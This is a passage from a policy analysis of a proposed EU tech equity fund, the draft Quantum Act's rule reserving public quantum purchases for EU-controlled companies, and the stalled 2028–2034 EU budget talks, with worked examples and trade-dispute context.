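| Foreign takeovers | Keep a company in European hands, if the stake or veto is strong enough | Buyers or stock markets that let other investors sell |
| AI models | Pay for research and training | Computing power and paying customers |
| Advanced AI chips | Support European designers | Factories, software and many years of work |
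| Cloud services | Help providers build data centres | Customers willing to switch, and grid connections |
| Quantum components | Keep small specialist suppliers independent | Materials that Europe does not produce |

Equity probably achieves the most per euro in the last row. A company that makes good lasers or cooling systems for quantum computers may be worth only €100 million. If a foreign competitor buys it, every European manufacturer that uses its parts becomes more dependent. A €30 million stake with a veto over a sale could prevent that, and twenty such stakes would cost less than 2% of the fund. But officials have described much larger investments than any of these suppliers could use.

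## Whether contracts and support should be reserved for European-controlled companies

European quantum companies need customers as well as shareholders, and public bodies are among the few buyers so far. The draft Quantum Act would reserve much of this public demand for companies under European control. Officials describe a wide exception for countries in a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, which include the United States, Britain and Switzerland, although some early reports suggested a near-total ban on foreign suppliers. With that exception, the ban on bidding would fall mainly on China. The Act's limits on the parts European manufacturers buy may be a bigger risk to them than the bidding ban.

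### The control test

Stanciuc reports that a company counts as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it. Where the company operates doesn't matter, so a factory in Bavaria with 500 German employees fails the test if an American group owns it.

Press accounts of the draft mention no ownership percentage. Other EU laws with a similar test, such as the European Defence Fund regulation, define control as the ability to have decisive influence over a company, directly or through others. A shareholder with more than half the votes normally has that influence. Under EU merger rules, a smaller shareholder also has control if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers.

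The Act may well use the same definition. The Parliament and the Council could add a fixed limit on foreign ownership. This would be easier to check but also easier to get around, since an investor could stay just below the limit and negotiate strong veto rights.

### Who could sell to public bodies

According to the draft, public purchases of quantum technology must be limited to "Union controlled entities" for reasons of security and "technological autonomy". *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement* (Chu, 2026) quotes the passage from a Reuters report. Companies could also bid if they come from a country that has a reciprocal partnership with the EU or belongs to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement. China does not belong to that agreement, whose members open many of their public contracts to one another's suppliers.

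An anonymous senior EU official said companies from member countries would in principle be treated the same as EU-controlled ones, according to *欧盟耍小心机* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The official added that security concerns could still justify limits on individual tenders.

In Stanciuc's stricter account, public bodies may buy only from EU-controlled companies and from partners that the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. An article by Stanciuc from earlier the same day mentions only "some public contracts". These accounts are consistent if the WTO agreement counts as one of those agreements, as the official's remark implies. "Near-total ban" would then be accurate for Chinese suppliers but not for American ones.

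The exception may still be narrower than it sounds, because the WTO agreement covers only the public bodies and types of purchase that each member has listed, and only above certain values. The EU's list includes the Commission and national ministries but does not name EuroHPC, which announced in 2022 that six planned quantum computers would use purely European technology. EuroHPC, the EU's most important buyer of these machines, could therefore continue to favour European suppliers even if ministries had to consider American ones.

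The rule would also apply to subcontractors. A European company could not win a contract and then hand the work to a Chinese one.

### Strategic projects and critical parts

Strategic projects would have tighter rules than ordinary tenders. The strict conditions for companies outside EU control would also apply to suppliers of critical components, according to the introduction to the statements by Kettemann and colleagues. The WTO agreement would not help an American company here, because it covers purchases, not subsidies.

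The introduction does not list the conditions. One possible model is the European Defence Fund, which admits an EU-based company under foreign control if the government of the country where it is based approves guarantees that the owner cannot obstruct the work or obtain sensitive information from it.

Reports also differ on components. Stanciuc writes that the draft would let the Commission reserve certain critical parts for EU-controlled suppliers, while GeekRadar writes that a single imported part would not decide whether a bid qualified. These can both be true, because imported parts would be acceptable unless the Commission had restricted that kind of part. The effect would depend on which parts the Commission chooses, and no list has emerged.

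### Three invented companies

The following results assume that the WTO exception works as the official described and that control means decisive influence.

| Company | Ordinary tender | Tender limited for security reasons | Strategic project |
|---|---|---|---|
| German subsidiary of an American group | Can bid through the WTO exception | Cannot bid | Must meet the strict conditions |
| French start-up with a 40% American investor that lacks control | Can bid | Can bid | Can join |
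| The same start-up if the investor has control | Can bid through the WTO exception | Cannot bid | Must meet the strict conditions |
| Dutch company whose machine has an imported refrigerator | Can bid unless the Commission restricts refrigerators | Same | Same |

A German subsidiary of an American company fails the control test however many people it employs in Germany. It can still bid for ordinary contracts because the United States is party to the WTO's procurement agreement. A subsidiary of a Chinese group would not have that option.

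**The French start-up** is the hardest case. If its three founders hold the other 60% and vote together, they can outvote the American investor, and the company passes. It probably fails if the investor can veto the budget or the choice of chief executive, a right that large investors in young companies often ask for. It could also fail without any veto if the 60% belongs to hundreds of small shareholders, many of whom don't vote. If only 70% of all shares are voted at a typical meeting, the American investor's 40% stake gives it 57% of the votes cast.

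The Dutch company passes the control test even though its refrigerator is imported. But if the Commission restricted refrigerators after the company had designed its machine around an American model, the company might have to redesign and retest the machine before the next tender.

A company can also come under non-European control after it wins a contract. In 2025 the American company IonQ bought control of ID Quantique, a Swiss maker of quantum encryption equipment. If an EU-controlled supplier were sold in the same way, a ministry would need to know whether it could keep the contract, end it or block the transfer of sensitive information. The Parliament and the Council should settle this in the law, because replacing a machine halfway through its life is expensive.

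### Whether the fund would use the same test

Published accounts mention the control test for public purchases and strategic projects, but not for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. The European Commission's announcement sets no ownership condition for the fund. Officials say it would invest in European companies, which could mean companies that are based in the EU, under EU control, or both.

The strictest version of this restriction would work against the fund's purpose. The French quantum computer maker Pasqal listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York in August 2026 after merging with an American investment vehicle, Guancha reports. A senior EU official cited it as a company that had to look outside Europe for money to grow. If the fund rejected companies under American control, it could not help bring back a company that had come under such control by raising money abroad.

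The fund could also help companies pass the test. If it bought new shares equal to 20% of the French start-up, the American investor's holding would fall from 40% to 32% and the founders' from 60% to 48%, so the founders would need the fund's votes to keep a majority. This would work only if the fund were itself EU-controlled, which could limit the influence it offers to non-EU investors.

According to Guancha, Pasqal lost its place in a French national defence project a month after listing. The site does not give France's reason. Listing abroad does not by itself give foreigners control of a company, so the case suggests that governments may apply stricter standards than the Act's test when they buy for defence.

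### Public demand and foreign control

The Commission has for some time wanted to use public purchasing to build the quantum industry. Its 2025 consultation suggested giving priority to European quantum technology, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission opens initial call for evidence*. In September 2026 Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, said procurement was one way the Quantum Act would help European quantum companies grow, Tar reports. France and Germany listed both procurement and international cooperation among seven priorities in a joint paper, according to MLex's *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany*.

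The best historical example is the US government's early purchases of integrated circuits, the first modern chips. In 1962 it bought the country's entire output, at about $50 per chip. By 1968 the price had dropped to just over $2, and private customers bought most of the chips. Military and space programmes had paid for the expensive early years, when manufacturers were learning to make chips reliably. European supporters of the Act hope public orders will do the same for quantum technology.

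But those programmes bought chips because they needed small, light electronics, and several American manufacturers competed to supply them. Few public bodies have a similar need for a quantum computer today. If a government buys one mainly to support the supplier, the supplier learns less about what other customers will want.

The control test also has a security purpose. A quantum computer needs frequent recalibration and repair, often by the supplier's staff. In September 2024 the United States introduced export controls on quantum computers and some of the refrigerators they need. It exempted countries with equivalent controls, but a future administration could withdraw the exemption. A European public body with an American machine might then lose access to spare parts or upgrades. A European supplier would be less exposed to these controls, though it could still depend on American components.

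This argument is strong for machines that handle defence or intelligence work. It is weaker for a university that uses a quantum computer to study molecules, because the university could survive an interruption. In such cases, a buyer could reduce the risk by requiring a stock of spare parts, local technicians and the right to keep using the software if the supplier withdrew. Every bidder would have to meet the same terms, so an American company willing to accept them could compete.

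The WTO exception weakens the industrial argument more than the security one. American companies are the main competitors of European quantum computer makers. If American companies can bid for ordinary contracts, excluding Chinese companies will send relatively little extra business to European ones. Narrowing the exception would send them more, but it would also raise costs and put the EU in conflict with its treaty partners.

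### Prices, parts and investors

Suppose a public computing centre receives bids for machines of equal quality, €16 million from an American company and €20 million from an EU-controlled one. Limiting the tender to EU-controlled companies would make the centre pay €4 million, or 25%, more. The extra cost may be justified for a secure military system, but a research centre with a fixed budget would have to cut other spending.

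Reserving contracts for European-controlled companies could do more harm by slowing progress than by raising prices. Researchers who get a weaker machine, or wait two years for a European one, have less chance to find useful applications. Those applications would create demand for every quantum company, including the European ones the rule is meant to help.

Stanciuc reports that companies raised similar worries about components at the European Quantum Technologies Conference in Dublin on 30 November. Cécile Perrault of the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) called the proposal "great" but warned about its restrictions on critical components. QuIC's members have the most to gain from a preference for European machines, but they may still want to buy the best foreign parts.

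At the same conference, Lene Oddershede mentioned quantum materials that Europe does not produce. Requiring a part to come from an EU-controlled supplier has no useful effect where no such supplier exists.

DIGITALEUROPE had made much the same case in December 2025. It wanted any "Buy-European" rules to remain fully compatible with research, manufacturing and investment involving like-minded countries, and named the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan as important partners. It warned that barring European companies from foreign technology could set back innovation, because they rely on trusted partners for critical parts. Its members include American companies such as IBM and Microsoft, which would lose sales under strict rules. But its argument about parts is hard to dismiss, because European manufacturers also raise it.

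Reserving contracts for European-controlled companies could raise prices and still leave buyers dependent on other countries. For example, Bluefors, one of the world's leading makers of refrigerators for quantum computers, is Finnish, so European buyers would still have a good supplier if the Commission excluded foreign ones. But Bluefors would face less competition and could charge more. It also owns Cryomech, a company in New York State that makes coolers for these refrigerators, so a cooler from an EU-controlled company could still be subject to American export controls. Most of these refrigerators also need helium-3, a rare gas that comes largely from the American and Russian nuclear weapons programmes.

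To protect Europe from foreign export orders, the Commission would have to consider where suppliers make a part as well as who controls them. If the aim is to protect a small European supplier from foreign competition, a purchase commitment would help it while leaving other European companies free to use a better part.

The rules could also discourage foreign investment. If an American fund accepts fewer vetoes so that a start-up can pass the test, the fund has less protection and will pay less for the start-up's shares. The European Parliament briefing calls more private investment key to Europe's quantum ambitions, and American investors are an important source of it. The effect should be modest for start-ups that sell mostly to businesses, but it could be serious for those that depend on defence contracts or hope to join a strategic project.

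### Procurement treaties and retaliation

A control test without exceptions would almost certainly conflict with the WTO agreement. Members must not treat a locally established supplier, such as the German subsidiary of an American group, worse because it is foreign-owned, at least for the purchases they have listed. That probably explains why the draft makes an exception for countries that belong to the agreement.

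The agreement lets governments depart from its rules for purchases indispensable for national security or defence. An encrypted link between defence ministries should qualify. A medical imaging system in a civilian hospital would be much harder to justify, and Guancha lists medical imaging among the equipment American companies could bid to supply. If public bodies routinely used security limits, the exception for partner countries would lose much of its value, and those countries could bring a dispute.

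In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against EU technology rules that it considered discriminatory by imposing fees or restrictions on European service companies, including Mistral. A rule that lets American companies bid gives Washington less to object to, but a restriction on American components could renew the dispute.

British and Swiss companies also have a lot at stake because they sell specialised equipment to the neighbouring EU market. They have some reason to be wary of how the EU applies security rules. In 2021 the Commission proposed excluding British and Swiss researchers from sensitive quantum projects in Horizon Europe, but it eased the plan after universities and several member states objected. The WTO exception would protect these companies in ordinary tenders, but they too would need to meet the strict conditions to join a strategic project.

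China has a weaker legal case because it never joined the procurement agreement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 and 2025 that companies from countries without such an agreement have no right to equal treatment in EU tenders. Chinese objections are therefore more about fairness and cost than about treaty rights.

Huo Jianguo of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies called the exclusion "outright discrimination", Chu reports in the state newspaper Global Times. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU accepted that the EU needs its own quantum industry and secure supplies, but warned that closed blocs would make innovation more expensive. It also asked the EU to respect reciprocity, though China itself has given domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing since January 2026.

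The physicist Guo Guoping, who co-founded the Chinese quantum computer maker Origin Quantum, told the newspaper that Chinese quantum equipment performs well for its price. He has a commercial interest in the European market, but some European laboratories would probably save money by buying Chinese equipment. Whether they should depends mainly on security, since few European governments would want a Chinese company to maintain a machine that handles sensitive research.

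Countries whose companies are excluded could retaliate. In June 2025 the EU excluded Chinese companies from public medical-device contracts worth more than €5 million, arguing that Chinese hospitals discriminated against European suppliers. China imposed similar limits on European companies about two weeks later. Retaliation limited to quantum technology would probably do Europe little harm, because several European countries already restrict exports of quantum computers. China could do far more damage by limiting supplies of rare earths or chips, as the Nexperia dispute showed, though a market as small as quantum procurement may not be worth that escalation.

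### How the rules might change

Member states have disagreed over this kind of preference before. A leaked draft of the Industrial Accelerator Act, a separate law to support European manufacturing, dropped quantum computing, AI and semiconductors from the technologies that companies would have to make in Europe to receive public money. The Quantum Insider's *Leaked Draft Reportedly Shows Quantum Among Technologies Removed From EU Industrial Policy* (2026) attributes the change to divisions over protectionism. The Quantum Act revives the preference but bases it on who controls a company instead of where it makes its products. Governments that opposed the manufacturing requirement may try to weaken this one too.

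They may also ask whether excluding Chinese bidders requires a quantum law. According to *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China* (Tao and Ma, 2026), the Commission proposed a general Public Procurement Act in September 2026 that would let public buyers reject bids from countries outside the EU's procurement agreements. If both laws pass, the Quantum Act will require ministries to reject Chinese quantum companies, which the general law would only allow them to do.

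The power over components has no obvious equivalent in the general law, and it could do the most harm if the Commission used it too early. The Parliament and the Council could require the Commission to show that EU-controlled companies can supply enough of a part, at the necessary quality, before restricting it. They could also give manufacturers a few years to change their designs. With those limits, the Commission could still respond to a dangerous dependence, and a European company would not lose a contract because nobody in Europe makes the part it needs.

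## Whether the EU budget will supply the public share

Even the smallest version of the EU's next seven-year budget that leaders have discussed could cover the fund's estimated public share of about €7 billion. But leaders failed to agree on the budget the night after the Commission announced the fund, and the main drafts all predate the announcement. A late deal, or one that leaves the fund out, would hurt the fund more than a modest cut in the total budget.

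### How the budget becomes law

National leaders first settle the totals in the European Council, and ministers then turn the deal into law, according to a timeline by the German pro-European network EBD (2025). The budget needs the unanimous agreement of the governments and the consent of an absolute majority of the Parliament's members, or 361 of 720, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Members cannot amend the budget when they vote on it, so their negotiators try to influence it beforehand.

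The laws for individual spending programmes follow the same procedure as the Quantum Act, which requires a qualified majority of governments. A single government opposed to the fund could not veto the programme that pays for it, but it could hold out for a smaller budget. New sources of EU revenue are the hardest to pass, because every member state must also ratify them.

### The European Competitiveness Fund

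The most likely source of EU money is the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 as part of a budget of nearly €2 trillion. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund* places it in the budget's €589.6 billion competitiveness section. The €410 billion includes €175 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe. The French think tank IDDRI puts the fund at €234 billion without Horizon Europe.

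In June 2026, Cyprus, then chair of the Council of ministers, published the first draft compromise with figures. The draft, Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), gives the Competitiveness Fund €199 billion in 2025 prices, which exclude future inflation. era.gv.at's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026) gives the draft's Horizon Europe budget with inflation included. Converted at the same rate, the Competitiveness Fund's budget would be about €225 billion, 4% less than the Commission proposed.

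More than half of that money would go to defence, space and other security spending. Digital technology would get €43.6 billion, or about €49 billion with inflation. If the equity fund's €7 billion all came from the digital money, it would use up a seventh of it, leaving less for AI, chip and cloud projects. The Commission could spread the cost by also drawing on the separate allocation for health and biotechnology, or on the innovation part of Horizon Europe, which pays for the European Innovation Council.

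The EU could also use a guarantee. The Cyprus draft would let it guarantee up to €70 billion of investment by the European Investment Bank Group and other public banks. At least €17 billion of the Competitiveness Fund would have to go through the instrument that provides these guarantees. This €17 billion is more than twice the equity fund's estimated public share, but many other projects would compete for it.

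Later drafts made deeper cuts, and competitiveness lost more than the budget as a whole:

| Draft | Cut to the whole budget | Cut to competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, June 2026 | 2% | About 4% of the Competitiveness Fund |
| Ireland, October 2026 | 8% | 12.8% |
| António Costa, November 2026 | 10% | About 16% of the competitiveness section |

Ireland, which took over the presidency from Cyprus in July, proposed cutting the budget by €141 billion overall while protecting farm and regional funds, according to The Brussels Times' *Ireland proposes €140 billion EU budget cut* (2026). The competitiveness figure comes from Carla Tavares, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, in The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026).

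Competitiveness funding is easier to cut because nobody knows in advance who will receive it. Most farm and regional funding comes with a fixed amount for each country, so a prime minister can see exactly how much their country would lose from a cut. Companies and universities compete for money from the Competitiveness Fund, so no government can be sure how much its country's applicants would have won.

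Costa, the president of the European Council, still proposed raising competitiveness spending by 120% over the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). If his 16% cut fell evenly, the Competitiveness Fund would keep about €197 billion. The equity fund's €7 billion would be 3.6% of that, compared with 3% under the Commission's proposal.

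### The November summit

Gupta writes that leaders failed to agree on the budget the night after the announcement and that Costa cancelled the second day of talks. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) also reports that the leaders met on Thursday 26 November and gave up early on Friday after more than 12 hours. Euronews' *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines* (2026) describes the talks as "messy and bitter".

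*Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest account of the budget talks. Costa had proposed a budget of about €1.78 trillion and spent Thursday meeting leaders in small groups. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria stayed away from some of the later meetings. A diplomat told Euronews there had been little detailed negotiation.

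Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden want a smaller budget. Most pay in more than they receive. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Costa's total was still too large and opposed new EU debt. But he and Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo wanted to put competitiveness and defence first, and Orpo said Costa had cut those areas too much. These governments could therefore support EU money for the equity fund while demanding a smaller budget.

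**The Friends of Cohesion** are 17 countries, including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, that defend farm and regional funding. Costa's plan would cut both below current levels, after adjusting for inflation. Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said she could not accept a deal under which Italy paid more and received less. The group's poorer members have few companies large enough for the equity fund, so their governments have little reason to give up regional funding for it.

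France does not fit neatly into either group. President Emmanuel Macron called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake" that would limit investment in European industry. His position is the most favourable to the fund, but he has less time than the other leaders to defend it because France elects a new president in the spring.

The Parliament wants a budget worth 1.27% of the EU's gross national income, excluding repayments of the EU's pandemic debt. That is nearly a third more than Costa's figure of 0.97%, which also excludes those repayments. The Parliament's negotiators rejected both the Irish draft and Costa's. In 2013 the Parliament also rejected the leaders' deal at first, but it later consented to the same total in return for more flexible spending rules. It is more likely to win changes to individual programmes than a much larger budget.

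Two other disputes, which have little to do with technology investment, could delay the equity fund's money. Merz made Germany's support for the budget conditional on all 27 countries helping to finance a new loan to Ukraine of up to €45 billion, but the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia want to stay out of the loan. Costa also proposed five new sources of revenue, including a tax on digital services. Zhu and colleagues report that Ireland said the tax would harm competitiveness and Luxembourg warned of American retaliation. Without the new revenue, governments would have to contribute more or accept a smaller budget.

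### Money from governments and public banks

Governments could also pay into the fund directly. If they supplied the whole €7 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would pay about a quarter, or €1.7 billion, a small sum for the German budget over seven years. But only seven governments have committed money to the latest European fund of funds for growing companies.

EU accounting rules make shares easier for governments to afford than grants. A government that buys shares on market terms exchanges one asset for another, so the purchase does not increase its deficit. If it borrows the money, its debt still rises, which matters for a country like France, whose deficit in 2024 was almost twice the EU limit of 3% of economic output. If the government agrees to take losses before other investors do, statisticians may treat the money it expects to lose as ordinary spending.

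National development banks such as Germany's KfW and France's Bpifrance have more experience with investment, but their main job is to support their own economies. The Cyprus draft would reserve at least a quarter of the minimum EU guarantee for institutions other than the European Investment Bank Group. That would reduce the national banks' risk, but they would still have to wait for the EU budget.

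The European Investment Bank could invest some of its own capital. Its statute limits its outstanding loans and guarantees to a multiple of its capital and reserves, and governments agreed in 2024 to raise that multiple from 2.5 to 2.9. The bank has to subtract any shares it owns from its capital and reserves before it calculates the limit, so buying €7 billion of shares would lower the limit by about €20 billion. The bank's group signed €89 billion of financing in 2024 and could probably manage that, but it would give up room for a lot of lending to make a riskier investment. Governments could avoid this trade-off by giving the bank more capital, as they did with €10 billion after the financial crisis, but that too would require all 27 to agree.

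Macron has endorsed the €50 billion figure without naming a French contribution. Zhu and colleagues do not report any leader at the summit offering or refusing money for the fund. This is weak evidence about whether governments will contribute, because leaders were arguing over a far larger sum, and a finance minister can hardly commit money before knowing who will control the fund and bear its losses.

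### The next decisions

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 17–18 December 2026 | EU leaders discuss the budget again |
| February 2027 | The Commission is due to give more details of the fund |
| 18 April and 2 May 2027 | French presidential election |
| During 2027, if leaders agree in time | Ministers and the Parliament vote on the budget and its programmes |
| 1 January 2028 | The new budget period begins |
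| Mid-2028, at the pace of the Chips Act | The Quantum Act enters into force |

According to the Council of the EU (2026), a budget deal by the end of 2026 would leave enough time to pass the necessary laws in 2027 and start paying out money in January 2028. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that leaders will meet that deadline. Macron said that if they missed it, he could not reopen and conclude the talks so close to the French presidential election, and his successor would take over in the second half of 2027. The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen has promised to halve France's net contribution to the EU budget. If she won, the fund could lose its most prominent supporter among national leaders and face a new opponent of the budget that would pay for it.

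### If the budget is late

If the new budget is not ready in time, the EU treaties keep the 2027 spending limits in force. This would keep money available for existing policies, but most current programmes expire at the end of 2027, and the Competitiveness Fund would have no agreed budget.

Leaders agreed on the last EU budget in July 2020. It became law in December, and Horizon Europe followed in April 2021, nine months after the deal. If leaders agreed on the next budget only in October 2027, the same pace would produce a Competitiveness Fund in about July 2028. The Quantum Act might have entered into force only shortly before then, so the late budget would add little to the delay the equity fund probably faces anyway. A budget dispute that lasted into 2028 would do more damage.

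Governments and the European Investment Bank could start the fund without money from the EU budget, as they did with the European Tech Champions Initiative. A few governments would have to pay first and trust the others to follow, and they would have more influence over the fund's rules than governments that joined later.

### If it is smaller or unchanged

If the EU budget supplied the entire public share and leaders cut that share by 16%, in line with Costa's plan for competitiveness, the fund would shrink from €50 billion to €42 billion, assuming six private euros for each public one. That would still be more than eight times the target of the Scaleup Europe Fund.

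Leaders could also drop the equity fund, as they did with a similar plan in 2020. In May of that year the Commission proposed a Solvency Support Instrument, which would have used about €31 billion of EU money to attract up to €300 billion of investment in companies weakened by the pandemic. Leaders removed it two months later to reach a budget deal. The Parliament then won about €15 billion more for other programmes but did not restore the instrument. The equity fund needs far less EU money, so dropping it would save less, but it too would be a new programme with no existing recipients to defend it.

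Even if leaders approved the full €234 billion that the Commission proposed for the Competitiveness Fund, the equity fund would have no guaranteed share. The Parliament and the Council could reserve an amount for it in the law that creates the Competitiveness Fund, which would give private investors a firm figure to plan around. Otherwise, the Commission would have to find the money in the Competitiveness Fund's spending plans, and national officials would help set the priorities. The equity fund would then compete with defence companies, chipmakers and AI computing centres for the same budget.
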